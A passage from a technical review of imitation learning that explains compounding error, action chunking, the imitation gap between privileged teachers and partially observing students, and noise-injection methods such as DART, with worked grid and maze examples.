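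In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a student's errors can grow exponentially with distance, even in systems that look safe. Their main result assumes that the teacher and the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action) are smooth and deterministic. It also assumes that the system is stable with or without the teacher in control, so the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially. The student does not know the dynamics and learns only from recordings of the teacher. It must also be simple: its average action changes smoothly with the state, it has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

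For some families of tasks that meet these conditions, a student can reach an error of order ε_n on the teacher's states after n demonstrations. In use, however, every method that returns a simple student has an expected extra cost, on at least one task in the family, of at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

L and M limit how sharply the student's average action can change with the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and more than 2 million at 300, although the second term caps the total. The result applies to every method that trains such a student from recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

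The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each has a two-dimensional state, and the teacher shows how to respond to errors in one direction but never in the other. Copying the teacher in the first direction cancels a link between the two directions that kept one of the systems stable. With one choice of constants, each step then multiplies an error in the undemonstrated direction by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other, where a is the student's response to that error. The error shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the error 7.5 per cent larger at each step in either system, and about 1,400 times larger after 100 steps.

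In simulations of a system built this way, the student's error when deployed rose during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better over time than all the learned policies in that comparison, because the effects of random pushes die out in a stable system.

Relaxing the limits on the student can help. In a simplified version of the problem, a student with memory can see what its last action did, work out which system it is in, and correct the error. But memory isn't enough in the worst case if the dynamics are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every step, up to a cap, for any student trained on the teacher's ordinary demonstrations. They also prove that cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the teacher's path, which is one reason to disturb the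 teacher.

These are worst cases. Walker2d has continuous actions too, and its regret stayed about the same up to 500 steps.

Many robot models round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, which makes the problem look discrete again. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can compound exponentially. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities meet a smoothness condition.

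### Predicting several actions at once

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the student predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this prevents error from growing exponentially with the horizon when the system is stable without feedback. If the chunks are long enough, the student's error when deployed is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

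Chunking works because a stable system shrinks errors by itself, while an imperfect student can enlarge them each time it reacts. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reaction can triple an error and the system then shrinks it by 10 per cent per step. If the student reacts at every step, the error can grow by a factor of 2.7 each time. If it reacts only every 11 steps, the factor for each 11-step cycle is 3 × 0.9^11, or about 0.94, so the error shrinks.

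The student has to carry out the chunk it predicts, because the feedback problem remains if it uses only the first action. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. They trained students on 100 demonstrations and gave them the full state. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number of actions predicted had a smaller effect.

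Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunking helps mainly because it lets a student carry on with a plan it could not have reconstructed from the current view. Teachers often rely on memory, while most students see only the last one or two camera frames. In four simulated tasks, the researchers compared teachers that used memory with teachers that reacted only to the current state. Students of the reactive teachers generally did best when they carried out one action at a time. In a furniture-assembly task, changing the teacher affected the best chunk length much more than measures to reduce compounding error did. Once students had a long enough memory, chunking no longer helped.

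This conflicts with the tool-hanging result, where the student saw the full state and the teacher needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues, whose own students had at least 200 demonstrations, suggest that Zhang and colleagues used too few, which would make compounding error larger. They also note that the tool-hanging teacher succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and that removing its failures may have made the remaining data depend on the past. Both explanations could be right, with compounding error mattering more when data are scarce.

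### Grid worlds, robot control and indoor navigation

Grid worlds come closest to meeting Foster and colleagues' conditions. The actions are discrete, and a planner that breaks ties by a fixed rule is deterministic. A network that sees the whole grid can often represent the planner. On an open floor, "go right to the last column, then up" works on a grid of any size, so failure need not grow with distance. In a maze, a longer route may require more computation to find, much as longer bracket strings were harder to complete.

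Robot control usually involves continuous actions, so stability matters most. Many robot arms have a low-level controller that pulls the arm towards each commanded position, which makes them stable enough for the chunking theorem. A robot that has to balance is not stable in this sense.

The guarantees also apply only if the robot is used under the same conditions as in the demonstrations. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies to control simulated arms using noisy readings of an object's position. Because the demonstrators steered towards the object, the arm's position also indicated where the object was, and the policies learned to rely on that cue. When a policy controlled the arm, the arm's position reflected only the policy's own earlier estimates. A constant error in the readings then affected all 15 policies that passed the study's checks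 more than tests on recorded states had suggested.

Indoor navigation often uses a few discrete moves, which avoids the problem of inexact copying. If the student controls its speed and direction continuously, the chunking theorem generally does not apply, because errors in position don't die away. A wheeled robot that starts 10 centimetres too far left and follows the same commands stays 10 centimetres too far left.

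Indoors, n can also be smaller than the number of demonstrations. If 10,000 demonstrations come from only 100 houses, they provide closer to 100 independent examples of how to behave in a new house. With n that small, the bound is useless even for a 100-bit teacher.

The requirement that the policy class contain the teacher is the condition that most clearly fails, because no policy that sees only camera images can match a planner with a map. Rohatgi and colleagues name this kind of privileged information as a possible source of misspecification in robotics.

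## What if the teacher knows where the goal is and the student does not?

A student that sees only camera images can't match a planner that has a map, but training can still bring it as close to the planner as its observations allow.

### The averaging formula

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, introduced the term "imitation gap" and proved what the student's best copy of its teacher looks like. Suppose the teacher acts on the full state s, and the student can learn any policy that depends only on its observation o. The policy with the lowest cloning loss is then

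$$\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

The right side averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look like o, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data.

The student has to give the same probabilities in all training pairs that share an observation. If the teacher went left in 70 per cent of these pairs and right in the rest, and the student goes left with probability p, the student's average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. More demonstrations give a more accurate estimate of the 70 per cent, but neither they nor a larger network move it towards 0 or 100.

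When the student lacks information that the teacher has, its error rate stops falling at a level above zero, even with more demonstrations, whereas more demonstrations can keep reducing the error rate when the problem is compounding error.

The average also leaves out any action that the teacher never takes. A teacher that knows where the goal is has no reason to look round a corner or consult a sign, so its clone doesn't learn to. The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* makes this point about asking questions. A well-informed person seldom needs to ask, and a model that clones this person asks just as seldom, although it knows less. Drawing an action from the average is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting as the teacher would if the guess were true, so the clone acts as confidently as if it had checked.

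### A T-shaped maze

Suppose a maze has a stem of 5 steps and two arms of 10 steps each. The goal is at the end of the left arm in half the episodes and at the end of the right arm in the other half. The student observes its position and whether the goal is in its current cell.

A shortest-path teacher always reaches the goal in 15 steps. Its clone can predict 14 of the 15 decisions with certainty but has to guess at the junction, so on average it agrees with the teacher on 14.5 decisions, or 96.7 per cent. But it enters the wrong arm half the time. The teacher only ever entered the arm with the goal, so no demonstration includes an empty dead end, and training doesn't determine what the clone does there. Even if the clone happens to step back, it is then in a cell where every demonstration moved outwards, so it returns to the dead end and never gets back to the junction. Its success rate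 is 50 per cent and its SPL is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

Now suppose the teacher doesn't know where the goal is. It tries the left arm first and, if that is empty, comes back and tries the right. This takes 15 steps when the goal is on the left and 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35 when it is on the right, for an average of 25. Every decision depends on things the student can observe or remember. A student with a single bit of memory, recording whether it has seen the left end, can copy this teacher exactly and reach the goal every time. Its SPL is

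$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15}{15} + \frac{15}{35}\right) \approx 0.71$$

The searching teacher performs worse than the planner, whose SPL is 1, but its clone has a higher success rate and SPL than the planner's clone. With four arms instead of two, the planner's clone would succeed 25 per cent of the time, with an SPL of 0.25, while the searcher's clone would still always succeed, with an SPL of 0.48 and an average of 45 steps. The searcher's clone has this advantage only if it has enough time to search. If episodes in the two-armed maze ended after 30 steps, it would also succeed only half the time.

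### A clone that keeps changing direction

Weihs and colleagues describe a similar task in which the clone fails differently. In their "lighthouse" grid, the student starts in the middle of a row of cells, with the goal at one end, and sees only a few cells to either side. The clone of a fully informed teacher moves left or right with equal probability until it sees an end of the row. Seeing either end reveals where the goal is, so the clone then goes straight there.

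If each end is 10 cells away and the student sees one cell to either side, this random walk takes 81 steps on average before the student sees an end. The clone needs about 91 steps to reach the goal, while the informed teacher takes 10. A student with the same view could average 19 steps by walking right until it saw the end and turning round if the goal wasn't there.

The clone in the T-maze sticks to its first guess, while the lighthouse clone guesses again at every step, because their training data differ. The lighthouse calculation by Weihs and colleagues assumes that training covers all states equally, including those where the student is right of the centre and the goal is on the left. An informed teacher would never go there. In recordings of the teacher alone, the goal is on the right whenever the position is right of the centre, so a clone trained on them would keep going the way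 it first went.

A two-dimensional version of the experiment put the goal in one of four corners and varied how far the teacher and student could see. Each combination was tested with 25 trained students, each run for 200 episodes. Students did almost as well as their view allowed when the teacher had the same view. They did much worse when the teacher could see slightly further than they could, but the largest differences in view did not always give the worst results.

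### When the student remembers its own moves

Memory helps a robot search, but it can also mislead a student that learns from recordings of a better-informed teacher. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

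The model then has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random and, because the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings, predicts with certainty that its box holds the prize. The right probability is still one half, because a choice is evidence of where the prize is only if the chooser knows, as the teacher did. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

In a longer example, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The teacher pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the teacher pulls an arm, the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, are therefore multiplied by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull doesn't pay, those odds are also multiplied by 0.25/0.75, or one third. A student that treats its own pulls as if the teacher had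 made them applies both factors, so it doubles the odds that an arm is the best even after a failed pull.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls by a student that makes this mistake. In one run, the student settled on a wrong arm from the third pull onwards, although only 5 of its 20 pulls gave a reward. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong arm. It found the best arm only in the third run. A student that updated its beliefs from the rewards alone was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of each of its three runs.

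In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the noise in a similar task and let each student play for 2,000 steps. Students that treated their own actions as the teacher's matched the teacher under some conditions and got stuck on a random arm under others, and small changes in the noise could switch the outcome. Cloning worked over a wider range of conditions when the teacher made more mistakes. Students that discounted their own actions matched the teacher whenever the feedback carried any information.

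The same problem appeared with simulated running robots. The teacher knew the target speed, but for one robot the student could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned student the last five steps of history, which should have helped it work out the target, made it perform worse. Students trained with DAgger did not show a similar drop in performance.

Training on more recordings doesn't fix self-delusion, however flexible the model is. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the student act during training while the teacher says what it would have done at each point. The student then learns how much evidence its own past moves give about where the goal is. A fixed set of recordings can't supply the teacher's answers, because if the student turns left where the recorded teacher turned right, the recording doesn't show what happens next, and another recording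 that starts with a left turn may have the goal somewhere else. Self-delusion matters less when the observations quickly reveal what the teacher knows, as when the goal is visible from the start.

### Imitating only where the teacher is predictable

Weihs and colleagues proposed a method called ADVISOR, short for Adaptive Insubordination, which follows the teacher where its actions are predictable and learns from reward elsewhere. During training, a second policy, the auxiliary, learns purely by imitation from the same observations as the student. The student's loss at each state is

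$$w \cdot \text{imitation loss} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{reward-based loss}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the auxiliary's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and α sets how sharply the weight falls as d grows. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, w is the auxiliary's probability of that action raised to the power α. With α = 10, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.90, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.001.

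PoisonedDoors is a task designed so that ordinary imitation fails. The student faces four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1, but opens only with a fixed ten-symbol code, one of 59,049 possibilities. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always takes it. A perfect clone of the teacher lacks that knowledge, so it opens one of those three doors at random and averages −0.67. The best policy for the student is to learn the code and get 1 every time.

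| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Other combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedDoors, reward | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava maze, reward | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Dark lava maze with a light switch, reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reaching a given point, success | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding an object, success | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

The first three rows give results from Weihs and colleagues, as the expected score of the best of ten randomly chosen training settings. In PoisonedDoors, students trained with reward alone learned to avoid the bad doors but didn't find the code. ADVISOR can use reward to choose the door and imitation to learn the code, which is probably why it succeeded.

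A clone can't learn actions its teacher never takes. In the dark maze, for example, the student sees nothing until it presses a switch, after which the lights stay on. The teacher plans from a full map and never touches the switch, so its demonstrations include no example of using it. The student also can't predict the teacher's moves in the dark. ADVISOR therefore gives more weight to reward until the student has found the switch, when imitating the teacher becomes useful.

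The last two rows come from photorealistic simulated buildings. In both tasks, the teacher advised the imitation-only students at states they had reached themselves, so a lack of recovery examples is unlikely to explain their poor result in object search. They did much better in the other task, where they knew the direction and distance of their target. This fits the imitation gap, although the two tasks also used different simulators. In object search, ADVISOR did not beat reinforcement learning on final success, but it learned faster, with 22.7 per cent success after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1 per cent for reinforcement learning.

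ADVISOR lacks two of cloning's main advantages because it needs a reward and practice. Its weight can also be low just because the auxiliary hasn't yet learned something it could learn. Weihs and colleagues suggested correcting for this by predicting the auxiliary's eventual performance, but did not test the idea.

### When a better-informed teacher can be followed

A student can sometimes catch up with a better-informed teacher. Swamy and colleagues studied tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, the student's history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes can be repaired. They proved that a student trained on its own states can then match the teacher's average reward over a long enough episode. For a student trained only on recordings, their bound on the loss adds up all its errors, including the early ones, and in some tasks the loss is that large. The positive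 result doesn't count time lost at the start because it averages over an episode of unlimited length, but that lost time matters when a robot has only 500 steps to reach a sparse goal.

In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider teachers whose extra information lets them get more reward than any student could. They give conditions that such a teacher must meet for its advice alone to lead the student to the best policy possible with the student's own information. The planner's advice in the dark maze can't do this, because that policy includes pressing the switch. For such cases, Walsman and colleagues propose ELF Distillation, which also learns from reward. It outperformed several other methods in grid mazes and a first-person video game.

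How much the teacher's advantage costs depends on how well the student can work out the hidden state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure this by the probability that the student would be wrong if it named the likeliest state given everything it had seen. They call the average of this probability at step h the decodability error, ε_h. If the student draws a state from its correct beliefs and acts as the teacher would there, and an episode pays at most 1, then

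$$\text{teacher's reward} - \text{student's reward} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h$$

With an error of 0.1 per cent at each of 100 steps, the student's success rate is at most 20 percentage points below the teacher's. In the T-maze, the error is 50 per cent until the student reaches the end of an arm, so the bound is useless after one step. The bound is also looser than necessary because it includes the student's uncertainty in the stem, where the teacher goes the same way whichever arm holds the goal.

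Song and colleagues compared copying an informed teacher with reinforcement learning from images, using simulated walking and running figures. The student saw the last three images, while the teacher saw the full state. Copying became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added more random noise to the motors. Based on their theory, this is likely because the student can estimate the current state well from past images when movement is predictable, but random movements keep creating new uncertainty. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could make it easier to copy.

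The teacher's knowledge can make the student learn less well even when the student has the same information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of each task from the demonstrator but not from the student. They proved a bound on how much worse than optimal the student performs across new tasks. One term in the bound grows as √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter shrinks that term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Hiding information helps only if the demonstrator can still solve the tasks by exploring.

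*PAST* (2026) shows a similar limit in work on language models by constructing a perfect teacher that teaches its student nothing. The student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which for ten bits happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so following the advice always works. But the student can't see its last bit in advance. Given what it can see, the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so learning to imitate it leaves the student choosing bits at random, as before. The student could have solved the task without any hidden information by repeating its first bit.

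The kind of extra information the teacher has also matters. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study of models that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves. This worked when the extra information was a rule shared by all inputs and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a problem. In navigation, a student can learn that kitchens are usually on the ground floor, but not where the goal is in one particular episode. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a privileged teacher lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. The models also backtracked less, like the clone in the T-maze that never turns round.

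### Telling the two causes apart

To find out why a student fails, it helps to know the highest agreement with the teacher that its observations allow. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives this ceiling for a student that always takes its most probable action. With a* for the teacher's action, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{a} P(a^* = a \mid o)\right]$$

In the T-maze, the ceiling on agreement is 96.7 per cent over the whole episode but only 50 per cent at the junction. It is therefore best to measure agreement on held-out demonstrations, at the steps where the teacher's routes to different goals first separate. Later steps can be misleading if the student has a memory, because the recorded history then includes the teacher's turn, which reveals the goal.

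If agreement at these steps is close to 100 per cent and the student still fails when it acts on its own, it probably lacks examples of recovery. If agreement levels off well below 100 per cent as the number of demonstrations grows, the student probably lacks information that the teacher has. Agreement can also level off because the network is too small or poorly trained, so the next step is to retrain the same network on the same demonstrations with the goal's position added to its input. In the T-maze, this would raise agreement at the junction from 50 to 100 per cent.

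Failures that remain after this change are more likely to come from missing examples, which the teacher can supply by labelling the states the student reaches. If the teacher labelled states before this change, an improvement wouldn't reveal which problem the student had, because Swamy and colleagues' results show that labels can also help a student with memory work out the hidden fact.

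## Does it help to disturb the teacher while it demonstrates?

A teacher that drives well stays on its path, so its recordings contain almost no recoveries. Noise injection adds random disturbances to the teacher's commands during the demonstration, which push it off the path so that it has to recover. The student doesn't act until training is over, so nobody has to let a half-trained policy drive a real robot.

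### Keeping the intended action as the label

At each step the teacher chooses an action, and with some probability the software swaps it for a different one. For a motor command or a steering angle, the software adds a small random amount instead. The robot carries out the altered action, but the software records the action the teacher chose. The teacher then chooses its next action from wherever the robot ends up.

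Suppose the grid robot is in the third cell of the bottom row and the teacher chooses right, but the noise sends the robot up. The recording still pairs the third cell with "right", which is the correct action. The robot is now in the second row, where the teacher would never have gone without the noise, and the teacher's next choice becomes a labelled example of what to do there.

If the recording kept the executed action, it would pair the third cell with "up", and the student would learn the noise along with the task. When noise replaces 10 per cent of the actions, the student that best fits these recordings gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.9. If it samples its actions from its probabilities, it crosses a 100-step walkway about once in 38,000 attempts. Always taking the most likely action fixes this in states the student has many examples of. Off the path, it may have only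 one example of a state, and a tenth of these single labels would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motor commands that range from −1 to 1. The noise was large, about 0.4 per command at the higher of two settings. Training on the intended actions improved performance, but training on the executed actions ruined it.

A hundred demonstrations of 100 steps contain 10,000 decisions. If noise disturbs 10 per cent of them, the robot departs from the teacher's choice about 1,000 times, and the teacher labels the state that follows almost every departure. Clean demonstrations contain no departures. Most of the new examples lie close to the path, since two disturbances in a row happen only about 100 times and three in a row about 10 times. But a student also reaches these nearby states first after a mistake, and if it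 corrects itself there, it seldom needs to know what to do further from the path.

### Matching the noise to the student's errors

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed disturbing the teacher about as much as the student's own mistakes would. The teacher gives a few demonstrations, and a student trains on them. The software then compares the student's choice with the teacher's at every step of demonstrations kept out of training, and uses the differences to set the noise. The teacher gives more demonstrations under that noise, and the student retrains on all the demonstrations. The cycle can repeat.

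For discrete actions, the rule is

$$\text{share of steps to disturb} = \frac{\text{average number of disagreements per episode}}{H}$$

If the student disagrees with the teacher on 4 of 100 steps, the software replaces the teacher's action on 4 per cent of steps with one of the other actions, chosen at random. For continuous actions, the noise matches the pattern of the student's errors, so a joint that the student controls badly gets larger pushes. Laskey and colleagues also scale the noise up to a guess at the student's final error, because a student usually does worse in the states it reaches itself than in those the teacher reaches.

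Their justification is a bound on distribution shift. Count the steps on which student and teacher disagree, once in the disturbed demonstrations and once in the student's own runs. The two averages differ by at most

$$H\sqrt{D/2}$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's runs and the disturbed demonstrations. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the student makes any mistake, because the teacher never takes that action. Noise makes D finite, and the rule above approximately minimises it. The bound is a guide to setting the noise and gives little assurance about the result. With four actions and a student that errs once per 100 steps, the matched noise level is 1 per cent and D is about 6.7. The bound then allows a difference of 183 disagreements in an episode that has only 100 steps.

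In experiments on four simulated walking and running robots, DART performed as well as DAgger, while plain cloning fell short on two. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by about 5 per cent during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data received over 80 per cent less reward than the teacher. DART also took about a third of DAgger's computing time on the humanoid.

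Laskey and colleagues then asked four people to teach a real robot to push household objects aside until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions, so every student trained on 40. Students trained without noise succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those trained with noise at three times the measured error and 72 per cent at six times. The researchers suspect the higher level was too much for the human teachers, but each student had only 20 test runs, so the gap between 79 and 72 could be chance.

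The total amount of noise seems to matter more than its direction. When Laskey and colleagues replaced the matched pattern with random ones in simulation, the random patterns did about as well as DART if the total was well chosen. Totals a hundred times smaller or at least ten times larger could lead to far higher errors. In practice, nobody knows the right total before training a student, which is why it is measured.

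### What the noise costs

Disturbed demonstrations take longer. If the goal lies straight ahead on open floor, a wrong move wastes up to two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. With 10 per cent of steps disturbed, 100 steps therefore cover about 80 cells of the route instead of 100.

Noise does more harm near hazards. On the narrow walkway, even 1 per cent noise ends most demonstrations within 100 steps, and 10 per cent noise ends almost all of them. The demonstrations that finish are those that happened to receive no noise, so they contain no recoveries. Noise injection can supply examples of recovery only where recovery is possible. One response is to add less noise in states where the task needs precision. Another is to collect the demonstrations in simulation, where falls waste only time.

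Noise also does little to supply missing information. In the T-shaped maze, with 10 per cent noise and four possible moves, noise pushes the planner into the wrong arm on about one in 30 visits to the junction, and the planner turns back at once. In the first cell of either arm, about 3 per cent of the labels therefore point back towards the junction. The rest still point outwards, so the clone still commits to its first guess nearly every time. It also still has no examples of what to do when that guess turns out wrong, because noise would have to push the planner ten times in a row for it to reach the empty dead end.

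### A guarantee for smooth systems

DART's bound reveals little about how errors grow, and with continuous actions they can grow exponentially with distance. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simpler method prevents this under certain conditions. They leave half the demonstrations undisturbed. In the other half, they add random noise of a fixed size σ to every action, equally in all directions, but record the actions the teacher intended. They collect all the demonstrations once, before training, and never measure the student's errors.

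The theorem assumes that the teacher is deterministic and reacts only to the current state, which the student also sees. The teacher's actions, the student's actions and the dynamics must all change smoothly with the state. With the teacher in control, the effects of a small disturbance must die away exponentially, but the system may be unstable without it, like a robot that has to balance. If σ is below a limit set by the smoothness, then

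$$\text{error when deployed} \le C\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the mixed demonstrations}$$

Both errors are squared differences summed over the episode. C does not depend on H, so the bound grows only in proportion to H. Under a further condition on how the errors vary, the factor of H disappears once the student is accurate enough. Within the limit, more noise is better, since doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter.

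Equal noise in all directions is enough because the noise, like the student's mistakes, can affect the robot only through its actions. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. In Simchowitz and colleagues' pair of systems, disturbed demonstrations would include errors in the direction that clean ones leave out, and the teacher's responses would show the student which system it was in.

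The clean half of the demonstrations covers states that the noisy half can miss. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the teacher moves a robot to a target point in one step and then holds it there. Under noise, the robot never quite rests on the target. If it has many joints, the random pushes almost always add up to about the same distance, so the recorded states form a shell around the target with none in the middle. A student can match the teacher perfectly on the shell and still act wrongly at the centre, which is where it goes without noise. A single clean demonstration would reveal the mistake because it includes the centre.

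In 300-step tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, cloning did as well as DAgger and DART when the noise was large enough, although those methods collected their data in five rounds. On HalfCheetah, the exact share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones. Laskey and colleagues had found that unmatched noise worked badly on similar robots, but their noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every motor command. The largest noise in the HalfCheetah tests was about 0.4 per command, so the results may differ mainly because of the amount of noise.

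The theorem fits robot control better than navigation. A shortest-path teacher does not react smoothly, since a small push near a pillar can switch the best route from the pillar's left side to its right. On a grid, the actions are also discrete. Noise can still provide useful examples in both cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Noise and long action sequences

Action chunking, in which the student carries out several actions before observing again, may help mainly by limiting compounding error. If so, noise injection should make chunking less necessary, and it should help most when the student observes after every action.

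Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm attaches a leg to a table. A scripted teacher with hidden memory gave the demonstrations, and the noise was smaller at steps that needed more precision. The researchers tried five noise levels and left between 60 and 90 per cent of the demonstrations without noise. Each student saw a single camera frame, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving a new frame.

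Moderate noise raised success both when the student carried out one action at a time and when it carried out eight or more. Too much noise, too little, or too few clean demonstrations gave worse results. The noise did not clearly lower the best number of actions to carry out at a time.

This counts only weakly against compounding error as the explanation, because the design had two opposing biases. The teacher worked through the task in stages and never went back to an earlier one, so if a push undid some progress just after a change of stage, similar-looking states received different labels. This favours students that stick to a long sequence. But the sequences were also recorded under noise. The second action in each is the teacher's response to a state that the noise has already altered, so the later actions don't follow from the earlier ones, which penalises students that carry out long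 sequences. Zeng and colleagues do not regard the experiment as a clean test.

### Noise calibrated to the student

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds disturbances to the recorded data instead of disturbing the teacher. It starts from HG-DAgger, in which the teacher takes over when the student gets into trouble and then hands back control. Software later shifts the recorded states of these corrections by random amounts and computes a smooth motion from each shifted state back to the recorded path. The teacher does no extra work and never has to control a robot that doesn't follow their commands.

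Wang and Kantor set the relative size of the noise in each joint from the differences between the student's predictions and the recorded actions. To find the overall size, they blend the student's actions with the recorded ones in simulation. They vary the student's share, measure how far from the recorded path the robot settles, and extrapolate to the case where the student has full control.

In the main test, a three-jointed arm had to reach a point among obstacles in a flat simulated world. The teacher was a planner. The first student cloned 500 demonstrations and succeeded 68.0 per cent of the time. Five rounds of corrections followed, and the whole process ran five times from the start. Noise levels in the table are multiples of the arm's usual movement in one step.

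| Noise added to the corrections | Success after round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed, 2 | 81.9% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| Fixed, 4 | 82.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Fixed, 8 | 83.9% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| Fixed, 16 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated | 82.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

Averaged over all five rounds, adding calibrated noise to the corrections raised success by 2.8 percentage points. This was a modest gain compared with the 12 points that corrections alone added in the first round. A fixed noise level of 4 did just as well, but finding the best fixed level requires training students at several levels, which calibration avoids.

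The best noise level also fell as the student improved, from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. A level of 16 helped at first but did harm by the end. This supports DART's idea that the noise should match the student's current errors, since a better student doesn't stray as far and so has less use for examples far from the path.

A second test used a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine compartment. Cloning succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time, and two rounds of corrections hardly changed that. With calibrated noise, success was 68.8 per cent after the first round and 63.4 per cent after the second. Each average had a standard error of four to six points, so the gain is uncertain. The software also shifted only the recorded joint positions and reused the original camera images, so the images no longer quite matched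 the positions.

### Random starts and shifted views

Starting each demonstration in a random place also takes the teacher off its usual path, without any noise. Suppose that on the ten-by-ten grid the teacher always goes right to the last column and then up. The student can reach the cell above the third cell of the bottom row by a single mistake, but the teacher passes through that cell only if it starts in one of the first three cells of the second row. A hundred random starts therefore give about three labels for it. Disturbing 10 per cent of steps in a hundred ordinary demonstrations gives about the same number, counting only pushes at the third cell of the bottom row.

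On a floor of 100 by 100 cells, random starts would probably give no label there, while noise would still give about three. Random starts are better for covering a small space, or for a robot that may have to start anywhere, whereas noise concentrates the examples near the route. It is also hard to start a robot in some states, such as halfway through a fall.

Shifting the camera image in software, as Pomerleau did for ALVINN, adds off-path examples without moving the robot. The correct action for a shifted image is harder to work out indoors than on a road. A robot beside a doorway may need a different manoeuvre after a small shift, and a single image doesn't show what was hidden behind the door frame.

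Evidence from simulated robot arms suggests that training on actions that don't match their observations can do harm. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks and compared two ways of adding variety. One method perturbed the recorded actions but left the observations unchanged. It made the policy more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts from the same start, but on some tasks it lowered the success rate of a single attempt. The other method trained a model to generate new observations and actions together, and used its output for half of each policy's training data. This raised success over ten attempts further, and single attempts succeeded at least as often as before. Sun and colleagues think the first method suffered because its altered actions did not always suit the observations. However, the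 generated pairs resemble the demonstrations, so they probably fill gaps between recorded examples more than they show how to recover from serious mistakes.

### Paths built backwards from the goal

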